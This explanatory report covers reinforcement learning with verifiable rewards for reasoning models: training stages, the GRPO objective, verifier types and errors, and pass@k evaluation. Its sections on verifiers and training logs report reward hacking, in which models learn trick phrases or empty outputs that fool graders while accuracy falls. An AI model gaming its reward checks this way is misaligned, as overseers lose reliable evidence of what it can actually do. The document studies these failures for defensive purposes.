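# Reinforcement learning for reasoning and fewer hallucinations in language models: how it is done and how its gains are verified

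## What these training stages are, and the two claims made for them

Reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning further trains a language model that has already learned from text. A language model is a program that continues a passage by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), drawing one, appending it and repeating. During RL, the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and an update to the model's numerical weights makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A period of this training is called an *RL stage*. Developers train models for reasoning mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and they claim that the resulting models reason better and state fewer falsehoods.

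### Two questions, four stages

Language models are usually trained in the order of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Two questions help show what each stage contributes, "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" and "In what year did Emmy Noether receive her doctorate?" The first can be answered by reasoning from the question, since 360 is 2³ × 3² × 5 and therefore has (3+1)(2+1)(1+1) = 24 divisors. The answer to the second is 1907, which someone who has never come across it can't work out by reasoning.

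Pretraining comes first and uses the most text, often trillions of tokens. The model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The text needs no human labels. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the stage that supplies grammar, relations between concepts and knowledge of the world. If many pages give 1907 for Noether, "1907" becomes the likely continuation. If only one or two do, the model may divide the probability among 1907, 1908 and 1910. The divisor problem is different because thousands of other factorisation exercises teach the model a method that also works on this one. Pretraining produces the *base model*, which is awkward to use. Because exam questions tend to come in lists, it may continue either question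 with another exam question instead of an answer.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model on prompts paired with good responses. For the divisor problem, the response is a worked solution, and for the Noether question, it is a sentence that includes a year. The model learns to answer and learns what an answer looks like. But demonstrations that always supply a year can also teach the model to supply one for people it learned almost nothing about in pretraining.

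The next stage is preference tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict their choices and use its scores as rewards. A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs, without reinforcement learning. Both methods train the model to give answers that raters prefer. A rater who skips the arithmetic may prefer a fluent solution that ends in 22, and one who doesn't look Noether up may prefer a confident answer of 1911 to an honest admission of doubt. Even so, van Duijn and colleagues list reducing hallucinations as a goal of this stage, along with politeness and following instructions. They give the goals of RLVR as objective correctness and stronger reasoning.

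RLVR replaces the rater with a check. The model writes several complete attempts at the divisor problem, each called a *rollout*. A *verifier*, here a few lines of code, extracts the final number from each rollout and compares it with 24. A match earns a fixed reward and anything else earns nothing. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the best-known example, used 1 and 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Because the verifier checks only the final number, a rollout that lists all the divisors, one that uses the exponents and one that makes a lucky guess all earn the same reward. A developer could write an answer key for the Noether question too, but RLVR training sets have consisted mainly of mathematics, code and instructions with checkable constraints, such as "write exactly three paragraphs". A typical RLVR run therefore doesn't test whether the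 model has the year right.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI brought the approach to wide attention on 12 September 2024 with a model called o1. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company reported that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to use its *chain of thought*, the written working that precedes an answer, productively. Its main evidence was o1's scores on the AIME, a 15-problem competition for strong American high-school students. On the 2024 papers, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. This single-attempt figure is called *pass@1*, the chance that one attempt is correct. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and picking from 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation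 at the time of answering. OpenAI published the scores and some sample reasoning, but not the details needed to reproduce the training.

Two months later, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name RLVR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, along with an open recipe. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, then applied DPO and finally RLVR. They acknowledged that others had already trained on checked answers to improve mathematics. They contributed by using the method as one part of training a general-purpose model, with about 30,000 prompts covering school mathematics, competition mathematics and precise instructions. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the 8-billion-weight model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-weight model stayed at 93.5%, probably because it had little room left to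 improve.

DeepSeek reported a much larger gain with R1-Zero, a model it made by skipping fine-tuning and running reinforcement learning directly on a base model. The company posted *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025, and a revised account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal Nature that September. R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME started at 15.6% and rose by the end of training to 71.0% in the January version, or 77.9% in the Nature article. Both report 86.7% when the model's most common answer across several attempts is used. During training, the responses grew longer, and the model increasingly went back over its own steps and tried alternatives, although no one had shown it examples of doing so.

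R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its written reasoning and was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in more stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions, then ran an RL stage on reasoning tasks. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and factual answers, and fine-tuned again on the whole collection. A second RL stage combined automatic checks with rewards for human preferences. The four-step order is therefore a convention. A model "trained with reinforcement learning" may have gone through one RL stage or several, with different rewards in each, and readers can't tell from the finished model's score which stage produced it.

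Current descriptions are close to the first one. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes.

### Terms that the claims depend on

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. A model hallucinates if it wrongly gives 1911 as the year of Noether's doctorate, or if its summary of a letter adds a meeting the letter doesn't mention, even if the meeting took place. The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers in a set of responses. Tests differ in which responses they count, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

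*Abstention* means declining to answer or stating that one does not know, as in "I am not sure of the year." A refusal on safety grounds also counts, though the reason is not a lack of knowledge.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If four in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only half are, it is overconfident. A well-calibrated model can still make many errors, as long as it gives those answers low confidence.

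*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, answers or near-copies of them in a model's training data. If a web page in the pretraining text contains the divisor problem with "24" beneath it, the model may answer correctly from memory. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish this from a milder problem in which the model has seen many questions of the same type. They argue that a model that has seen three GSM8K-style problems may still need real multi-step work to solve a fourth, but after ten thousand, solving another can be closer to muscle memory.

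*Benchmark overfitting* is improvement on a particular test that does not carry over to comparable new tasks. For example, a model might gain twenty points on last year's AIME but none on a new competition of equal difficulty. This can happen even if no test questions leaked into the training data. Lambert and colleagues saved copies of their 8-billion-parameter model throughout the final training stage and kept the one that performed best overall on two of their own benchmarks. This common practice favours copies that happened to do well on those two. To guard against this, they set aside a second group of tests and did not look at those scores during development.

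### Why one claim does not support the other

Claims of both kinds often appear together. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics benchmark, against 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that the hallucination rate on an internal benchmark fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. These may not be signs of the same improvement. The post describes an evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities, and 12.2 is roughly three times 4.2. The hallucination figure therefore probably measures whether the model describes its own tools and abilities correctly, rather than its accuracy on factual questions such as those about Noether's doctorate.

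Training a model to reason better could plausibly also reduce its hallucinations. A model that has learned to check its working might also catch a doubtful date, or notice that two recalled facts cannot both be true. Some factual questions take several steps, and better reasoning ought to help directly with those. This argument does not apply when the model lacks the fact it needs. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate this with a test item that asks for the name of a logical fallacy. Even a human reader who has never met the term cannot derive it from the question.

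A model's reasoning ability and its factual recall can differ widely. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scores 63.6% on the AIME but only 7.0% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while GPT-4o scores 9.3% and 38.2%. Because these are different models, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training. *DeepSeek-R1* comes closer to isolating it by also reporting R1's scores after each training stage.

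| R1 after | AIME 2024, pass@1 | SimpleQA, correct |
|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning | 59.0% | 17.8% |
| Reasoning RL stage | 74.0% | 28.2% |
| Second fine-tuning | 78.1% | 24.9% |
| Final RL stage | 79.8% | 30.1% |

Both columns rise across both RL stages, but this supports only the first claim, because the SimpleQA column counts correct answers and does not separate errors from abstentions. As an invented example, suppose that the model after its first fine-tuning faced 1,000 questions, answered 178 correctly, declined 400 and got 422 wrong. Suppose that after the RL stage it declined only 100, getting 282 right and 618 wrong. Its accuracy would have risen by the same ten points as in the table, while its wrong answers increased by almost half. Rewards that favor a right answer over an abstention, and treat a wrong answer no worse than an abstention, encourage a model to answer more often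 in this way.

A lower count of correct answers also doesn't necessarily mean more false ones. On a Chinese counterpart of SimpleQA, R1 answered 63.7% of questions correctly, against 68.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model. DeepSeek attributes the drop mainly to R1 refusing certain queries after safety training, and puts R1's accuracy without that training above 70%.

The gains in Lambert and colleagues' smaller model were more clearly limited to what it was trained on. Its GSM8K score rose by 3.3 points, but its score on PopQA, which tests recall of facts about people, places and works, went from 29.3% to 29.1%. Its score on TruthfulQA, which uses questions that invite popular misconceptions, fell from 56.1% to 55.0%. Changes this small are weak evidence of harm, but they give no sign that training on checked mathematics made the model more truthful.

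A low hallucination rate is also weak evidence that a model can reason. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero but solves no reasoning problems, such as counting the divisors of 360.

Someone judging a new model therefore has nine questions to consider. The first five below are about the reasoning claim, and the other four are about hallucination.

1. What did the verifier reward, and how did those rewards change the model?
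2. Did the training add new ways of solving problems, or make the model more reliable at ones it already had?
3. Did the model it was compared with get the same prompts, the same number of attempts and the same room to write?
4. Did the training data contain the test questions or near-copies of them?
5. Does the gain survive on new, altered and unpublished problems?
6. Does the model now answer questions that it used to decline, and get them wrong?
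7. Did the reward give any credit for admitting ignorance?
8. On short factual questions, how many answers were wrong, and out of which responses?
9. Does the improvement hold in long answers and everyday use?

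## Running the training stage: rewards, sampled answers and model updates

An RL stage repeats a cycle of sampling, scoring and updating thousands of times, with a different batch of prompts each time. *DeepSeek-R1* reports training R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 sampled answers (rollouts) per question. The maximum rollout length was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 from step 8,200 on.

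### From eight scored answers to one update

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for the divisor problem and two of them give the correct answer, 24. The verifier returns two 1s and six 0s, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each rollout gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 for the correct rollouts and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 for the wrong ones.

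The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct rollouts and lowers it for every token in the six wrong ones. This is crude, because if a rollout factorises 360 correctly but gets the last multiplication wrong, its correct steps also become less likely. Training still works because, over many rollouts, good steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

DeepSeek introduced this procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory and computation. *DeepSeek-R1* compared the two algorithms on mathematics problems. PPO did much worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly as well after careful tuning, so the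 main reasons to choose GRPO are these savings and its convenience.

GRPO adjusts the weights to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = E [ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β Dᵢₜ } ]

where ρᵢₜ = πθ / πold and Dᵢₜ = πref / πθ − log(πref / πθ) − 1, both computed for token t of rollout i.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights |
| E | Average over prompts and the groups of rollouts sampled for them |
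| G | Number of rollouts per prompt, 8 in the example |
| Lᵢ | Length of rollout i in tokens |
| Aᵢ | Advantage of rollout i, the same for all its tokens |
| πθ | Probability of the token under the model now, given the prompt and the tokens before it |
| πold | Probability of the token under the model that wrote the rollout |
| πref | Probability of the token under a frozen reference copy, usually the starting model |
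| ρᵢₜ | How far the token's probability has moved since the model wrote the rollout |
| ε | How far it may move before the push stops |
| Dᵢₜ | Drift from the reference copy, an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence |
| β | Weight of the drift penalty |

*Clipping* matters because trainers use one batch of rollouts for several updates. DeepSeek generated batches of 8,192 rollouts and split each into 16 parts, with one update per part, so the model had changed 15 times by the last part. With ε at 0.2, if a token in a correct rollout had a probability of 0.10 when sampled, it gets no further upward push once its probability passes 0.12. In a wrong rollout, the downward push stops once the probability falls below 0.08. Taking the minimum makes the limit one-sided, so a token in a correct rollout that has become less likely since sampling still gets the full upward push. DeepSeek set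 ε at 10 for R1's first RL stage, which raises the upper limit to 11 times the token's starting probability. It reports that a lower value can cut off the learning signal from many tokens, while a higher one can make training unstable.

The drift penalty D is zero when the model and its reference copy give a token the same probability. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the model now gives it 0.4, D is 0.5 − log 0.5 − 1, or about 0.19. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04. For R1, DeepSeek cut it to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so that the model could move far from its starting point in small stages.

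### Why unanimous groups produce no update

If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The prompt then affects the weights only through the drift penalty.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, turn this into an exact rule, ignoring clipping, the drift penalty and length. If k of the G rollouts are correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ) and each wrong one has −k/(Gσ), where σ = √(k(G − k))/G is the standard deviation of the rewards. Averaging the rollouts' contributions gives an update equal to σ times the difference between the average correct rollout's direction and the average wrong one's. The standard deviation therefore scales the update. With eight rollouts, it is 0.433 when two are correct, 0.5 when four are, and zero when none or all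 are.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G sampled answers will be all correct or all wrong with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight answers per group, that probability is 10% when the model solves the problem 25% of the time and 66% when it solves it 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick put the average at 44% across 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a dataset with recorded solve rates, so nearly half the sampling would go to groups that produce no update.

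Task difficulty is therefore an important setting. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate that progress on a prompt is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, where p is the share of attempts the model gets right. A problem the model solves half the time therefore yields about twelve times as much progress as one it solves 5% of the time. Problems also become easier for the model as it improves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, permanently removed each prompt once the model had solved it in at least 90% of attempts, which raised the performance that training eventually reached.

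The evidence on group size is mixed. By Bay and Yearick's formula, 11 rollouts capture 95% of the available signal on a problem the model solves half the time, but 69 are needed for one it solves 5% of the time. Khatri and colleagues varied group size from 8 to 32 rollouts with the total number of rollouts fixed, and the learning curves barely changed. Larger groups extract more signal from each hard prompt but leave room for fewer prompts, and these effects seem to cancel out at ordinary batch sizes.

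### Variants of GRPO

Because of the factor 1/Lᵢ, a wrong rollout of 5,000 tokens gets a tenth of the downward push per token that a wrong rollout of 500 tokens gets, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", drops this factor and also the division by the standard deviation.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, because the size of the update then scales with σ² instead of σ. A prompt with one correct rollout in eight has 44% of the weight of an evenly split one, compared with 66% under GRPO. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math the division raises the share of the learning signal that comes from very hard and very easy prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled. But the simulation didn't include a language model.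 When Khatri and colleagues trained one, dividing by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's or by nothing gave similar results, so a team with limited time need not tune this setting.

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) keeps the division and changes other parts of the formula, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) writes out in full:

- **Separate clipping limits.** With ε at 0.2, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the push stops, while one at 80% can reach 96%. DAPO raises the upper limit so that rare tokens, which may open a new line of reasoning, can gain faster.
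- **Mixed groups only.** DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Khatri and colleagues simply dropped such groups without replacing them, and this also raised final performance.
- **Averaging over tokens.** Every token in the group counts equally, which removes the discount for long wrong answers but gives long rollouts more total influence.
- **Cut-off answers.** A rollout that hits the length limit scores zero even if its reasoning was sound, and DAPO's developers treat that penalty as noise. Leaving such rollouts out of the update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

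Many recent recipes also drop the drift penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* (2025) omit it to encourage exploration, as does *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026). The argument for keeping it is that it stabilises training. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, any positive penalty weight β prevents complete collapse under a misleading verifier, but under a good verifier it also stops the error rate from falling to zero. This favours dropping the penalty for mathematics with a well-tested answer checker, and keeping a small one when a model does the grading.

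### How far more computation helps

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out which of these choices matter in long runs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of them, and fitted the pass rate on those to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (Rmax − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)ᴮ)

C is the computation used so far, R₀ the starting pass rate and Rmax the ceiling the curve approaches. Cmid is the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the study's largest run closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

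The fit separates changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only get the model there sooner. Longer rollouts, larger batches and a larger model raised the ceiling, but the first two slowed early progress, so shorter rollouts and smaller batches would have looked better in a short trial. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts ρ. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision in both also raised the ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61.

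Replacing DAPO's clipping with either of two newer rules also raised the performance ceiling. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole rollout instead of one per token. CISPO caps the weight of a token whose probability has changed too much, whereas ordinary clipping removes that token from the update. But these gains depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed, and most of the differences were in training speed. When a paper reports a large gain from one change to GRPO, the change may therefore have fixed a weakness that a better recipe doesn't have.

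Forecasts are less reliable outside the training domain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. Predictions for mathematics held up well, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable. An S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computation fitted the early data almost equally well, so early data can't show whether a plateau is coming. Later, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, and the run that mixed in code levelled off.

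The starting model also limits what the stage can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the better a model predicts text after pretraining, the higher it scores after a given amount of RL. In Khatri and colleagues' runs, a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much RL computation.

### Choosing a verifier

All of this assumes that the rewards are accurate. Verifiers can reject correct answers (false negatives) or accept wrong ones (false positives), and the main types of verifier differ in which error they make more often.

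*Answer matching*, the method in the divisor example, takes little compute and rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it may reject "twenty-four" when the key says 24. In studies that Gupta and Joshi review, rule-based checkers recognised 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. Accuracy also varies widely with configuration. Four set-ups of common checkers were tested on the same equivalent rewrites of the right answer, and the share they accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Matching also limits which tasks can be used, so DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it had no reliable way to mark them.

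*Program tests* run the model's code, so they can accept many different correct solutions. They miss errors that the test author didn't check for. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a known-wrong repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks. Having a model write the tests doesn't easily fix this, because 61.9% of model-written repair tests in the same audit rejected the correct solution.

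*Proof checkers* such as Lean verify each logical step of a formal proof. They can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended, and a mistranslated theorem may be trivial to prove. An audit of five Lean benchmarks recorded 4,833 findings, including empty and unprovable statements.

*Model graders* extend training to medicine, writing and other work without a single right answer, often by marking a response against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. They tend to accept wrong answers too readily. One language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test, where a rule-based checker accepted none. Graders can also be easy to fool with single symbols or stock openings, which raised the average rate of wrong acceptances to 80.6% for one 70-billion-parameter grader. Even a perfect grader will reward the wrong thing if the rubric's criteria are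 bad. DeepSeek avoided learned graders for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them.

When an answer key exists, a sensible compromise is to match answers against it first and use a small model to recheck only the ones that matching rejects. In one study, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. The study did not report how many wrong answers the small model accepted.

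### When the verifier is wrong

Rad and colleagues asked how much verifier error training can tolerate. If the verifier accepts a fraction TPR of correct answers and a fraction FPR of wrong ones, a correct rollout earns on average J = TPR − FPR more than a wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this gap but not its sign. In their model, therefore, training improves the language model when J is positive, stalls when J is zero, and makes it worse when J is negative. Learning slows as the false positive and false negative rates rise, and J reaches zero when the two rates add up to 100%.

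They tested this on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using eight rollouts per prompt and no drift penalty. They randomly flipped the test results at chosen rates, trained for 1,410 steps and averaged five runs. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J | pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
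| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The turning point matches the theoretical prediction, and a verifier that rejects 70% of correct answers still helps. At the same J, accepting wrong answers was more harmful than rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues also predict that noise only slows learning, so training at J = 0.5 should take roughly twice as many steps to reach the same result. Their runs were too short to confirm that noisy and clean training eventually reach the same result.

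Other experiments show that tolerance for wrong rewards varies by model. In results from Gupta and Joshi's survey, one Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, against 75.9% with clean rewards, while a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Some Qwen models improve on older tests even with random rewards, so a rising score is weak evidence that a verifier works.

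Real verifier errors are seldom random, and a model can learn to cause them. Suppose that one of the six wrong rollouts in the divisor example contains a phrase that makes the verifier accept it. Three rollouts now earn a reward, each with an advantage of +1.29. The phrase becomes more common, the verifier accepts more wrong answers, and J falls during training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues built a verifier for arithmetic tasks that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with it had a pass@1 of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with a clean verifier. An error that occurred only half the time did no such harm, because the model gained too little from it. A low error rate measured before training is therefore little protection if the errors follow a pattern that the model can reproduce.

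### Signs of trouble in the training logs

**Diversity can collapse** during training, as rollouts for the same prompt start to look alike. The share of unanimous groups rises, updates shrink, and the number of different methods falls. Rad and colleagues explain that this happens even with a perfect verifier, because the correct method that starts out most likely gets the most reinforcement and crowds out the others. Cheng and colleagues counted the distinct solution methods in up to 16 responses to each of 240 questions and found that the average fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Some narrowing happens because the model settles on what works, but narrowing can also reduce the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of many attempts. Trainers often watch *entropy*, the average uncertainty in the model's choice of next token, though Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on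 it as a sign that training is going well. Remedies include DAPO's higher upper clipping limit and giving easy prompts less weight. Kim and colleagues compute some updates at slightly altered model weights, which favours solutions that don't depend on exact weight values, and report more diverse answers with no loss of single-attempt accuracy.

**Longer answers that are no more accurate** on held-out problems are a warning sign, especially if wrong rollouts lengthen fastest or more of them hit the length limit. Growing length alone is not, since in R1-Zero length and accuracy rose together, and both jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit. The 1/Lᵢ factor is one possible cause, and scoring cut-off answers as zero can make the problem worse. Khatri and colleagues handled long rollouts by inserting a phrase that ends the reasoning and asks for a final answer, which gives the verifier an answer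 to mark.

**When a model exploits the verifier**, the training reward climbs while a trusted measure of accuracy stalls or falls. Without that second measure, the run looks successful. In one logic task that Gupta and Joshi discuss, reward and accuracy diverged at about step 250. Other cases are obvious from the rollouts. With one model grader, 94% of outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:", and with another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A sudden drop in length together with a jump in reward is therefore a reason to stop the run and read the outputs. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage, because longer use risked this kind of exploitation.

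Gupta and Joshi recommend logging a trusted reward alongside the training reward and measuring the verifier's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Repairs to a faulty verifier tend to be only partly effective. Retraining one grader on the tricks that had fooled it cut its average number of wrong acceptances during training from 655 to 42, but a new search found other tricks that worked up to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues tried switching between a faulty verifier and a perfect one. They needed the perfect one every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the phrase that the faulty one rewarded.

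## Finding out what the training changed in the model's reasoning

When a model scores higher after an RL stage, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. Pass@1 can't distinguish these cases because it averages over both. So researchers give the base model and the trained model many attempts at the same problems, and they examine and edit the reasoning each model writes.

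### Measuring success over many attempts

The simplest way to measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, is to sample k answers and see whether any is right. A single draw is noisy, so evaluators sample a larger number n, count the c correct answers, and calculate for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no correct answer. In the divisor problem, two of the eight rollouts were correct, so pass@4 is 1 − C(6, 4)/C(8, 4) = 1 − 15/70, or 79%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over repeated samples. The shortcut of putting the observed 25% success rate into 1 − (1 − p)⁴ gives 68%, and it is too low on average. When k equals n, there is only one possible choice, and the estimate varies as much as one from a single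 draw of k answers, so the last point on a published curve deserves some caution.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves A half the time and B 5% of the time. After training, the model solves A 95% of the time and B never. The averages over the two problems are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
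| 1 | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 42.4% | 49.9% |
| 3 | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 78.0% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 50.0% |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who asks once. With three or more attempts, the base model solves more problems, but this only helps a user who can pick out the right answer, for instance with a proof checker or a good set of program tests. Researchers also use pass@k at large k as a rough measure of what a model can do at all.

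### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this crossover in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, with versions of the same models that another team had trained by reinforcement learning. Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and visual reasoning, though the starting models for those tasks had already been instruction-tuned.

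The team also trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
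| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the held-out ones, while held-out pass@256, a measure of coverage, fell by 4.4 points. The later steps mostly helped on problems the model had already practised. The early losses are too small to mean much. Across the six algorithms the team compared, held-out pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model, and all six slightly beat the base model on the easier MATH500 test.

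Yue and colleagues conclude that a trained model's reasoning stays within what its base model can already produce. Their lists of solved problems fit this. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one the starting model missed. Judging by the probabilities the base model assigns to them, the trained model's solutions also look like responses the base model tends to write, but the team checked this on only two problems, which is weak evidence for a claim about all reasoning paths.

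Reduced randomness doesn't fully explain the lost coverage. The team raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, until its output was as varied as the base model's, but its coverage was still lower at large k. Distillation, in which a model is fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions, did raise coverage at every k. A network of this size can therefore learn to solve more problems than its base model does, but these RL runs didn't achieve that. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, likewise found that more questions lost a verified solution after RLVR than gained one.

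### Which problems the model loses

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces the losses to "boundary" problems, which the base model solves on roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Problem B in the example is one of these.

The cause, in this account, is a lack of evidence during training. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of eight-rollout groups contain no correct answer and so produce no update. Updates from other problems still change the same weights and make the model's usual approaches more likely. A rare correct method can therefore become too improbable to sample before it is ever rewarded. With unlimited rollouts, every correct method, however rare, would be rewarded and become more probable.

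Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with GRPO and classified 3,000 problems by how often the base model solved them. On average, the trained models failed to solve 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, and pass@256 on boundary problems fell by 39 points. An appendix table puts the loss across all categories at only 201, but the total cannot be smaller than the boundary loss if both counts cover the same problems. The study is therefore better evidence of which category the losses fall in than of their size.

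The proposed remedy, per-problem base anchoring, starts by sampling eight answers to each training problem from the frozen base model. If at least one is correct, GRPO proceeds as usual. If none is, a penalty for drifting away from the base model replaces the GRPO update on that problem. On held-out olympiad problems, Zhou reports:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
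| After GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After GRPO with anchoring | 29.0% | 73.0% |

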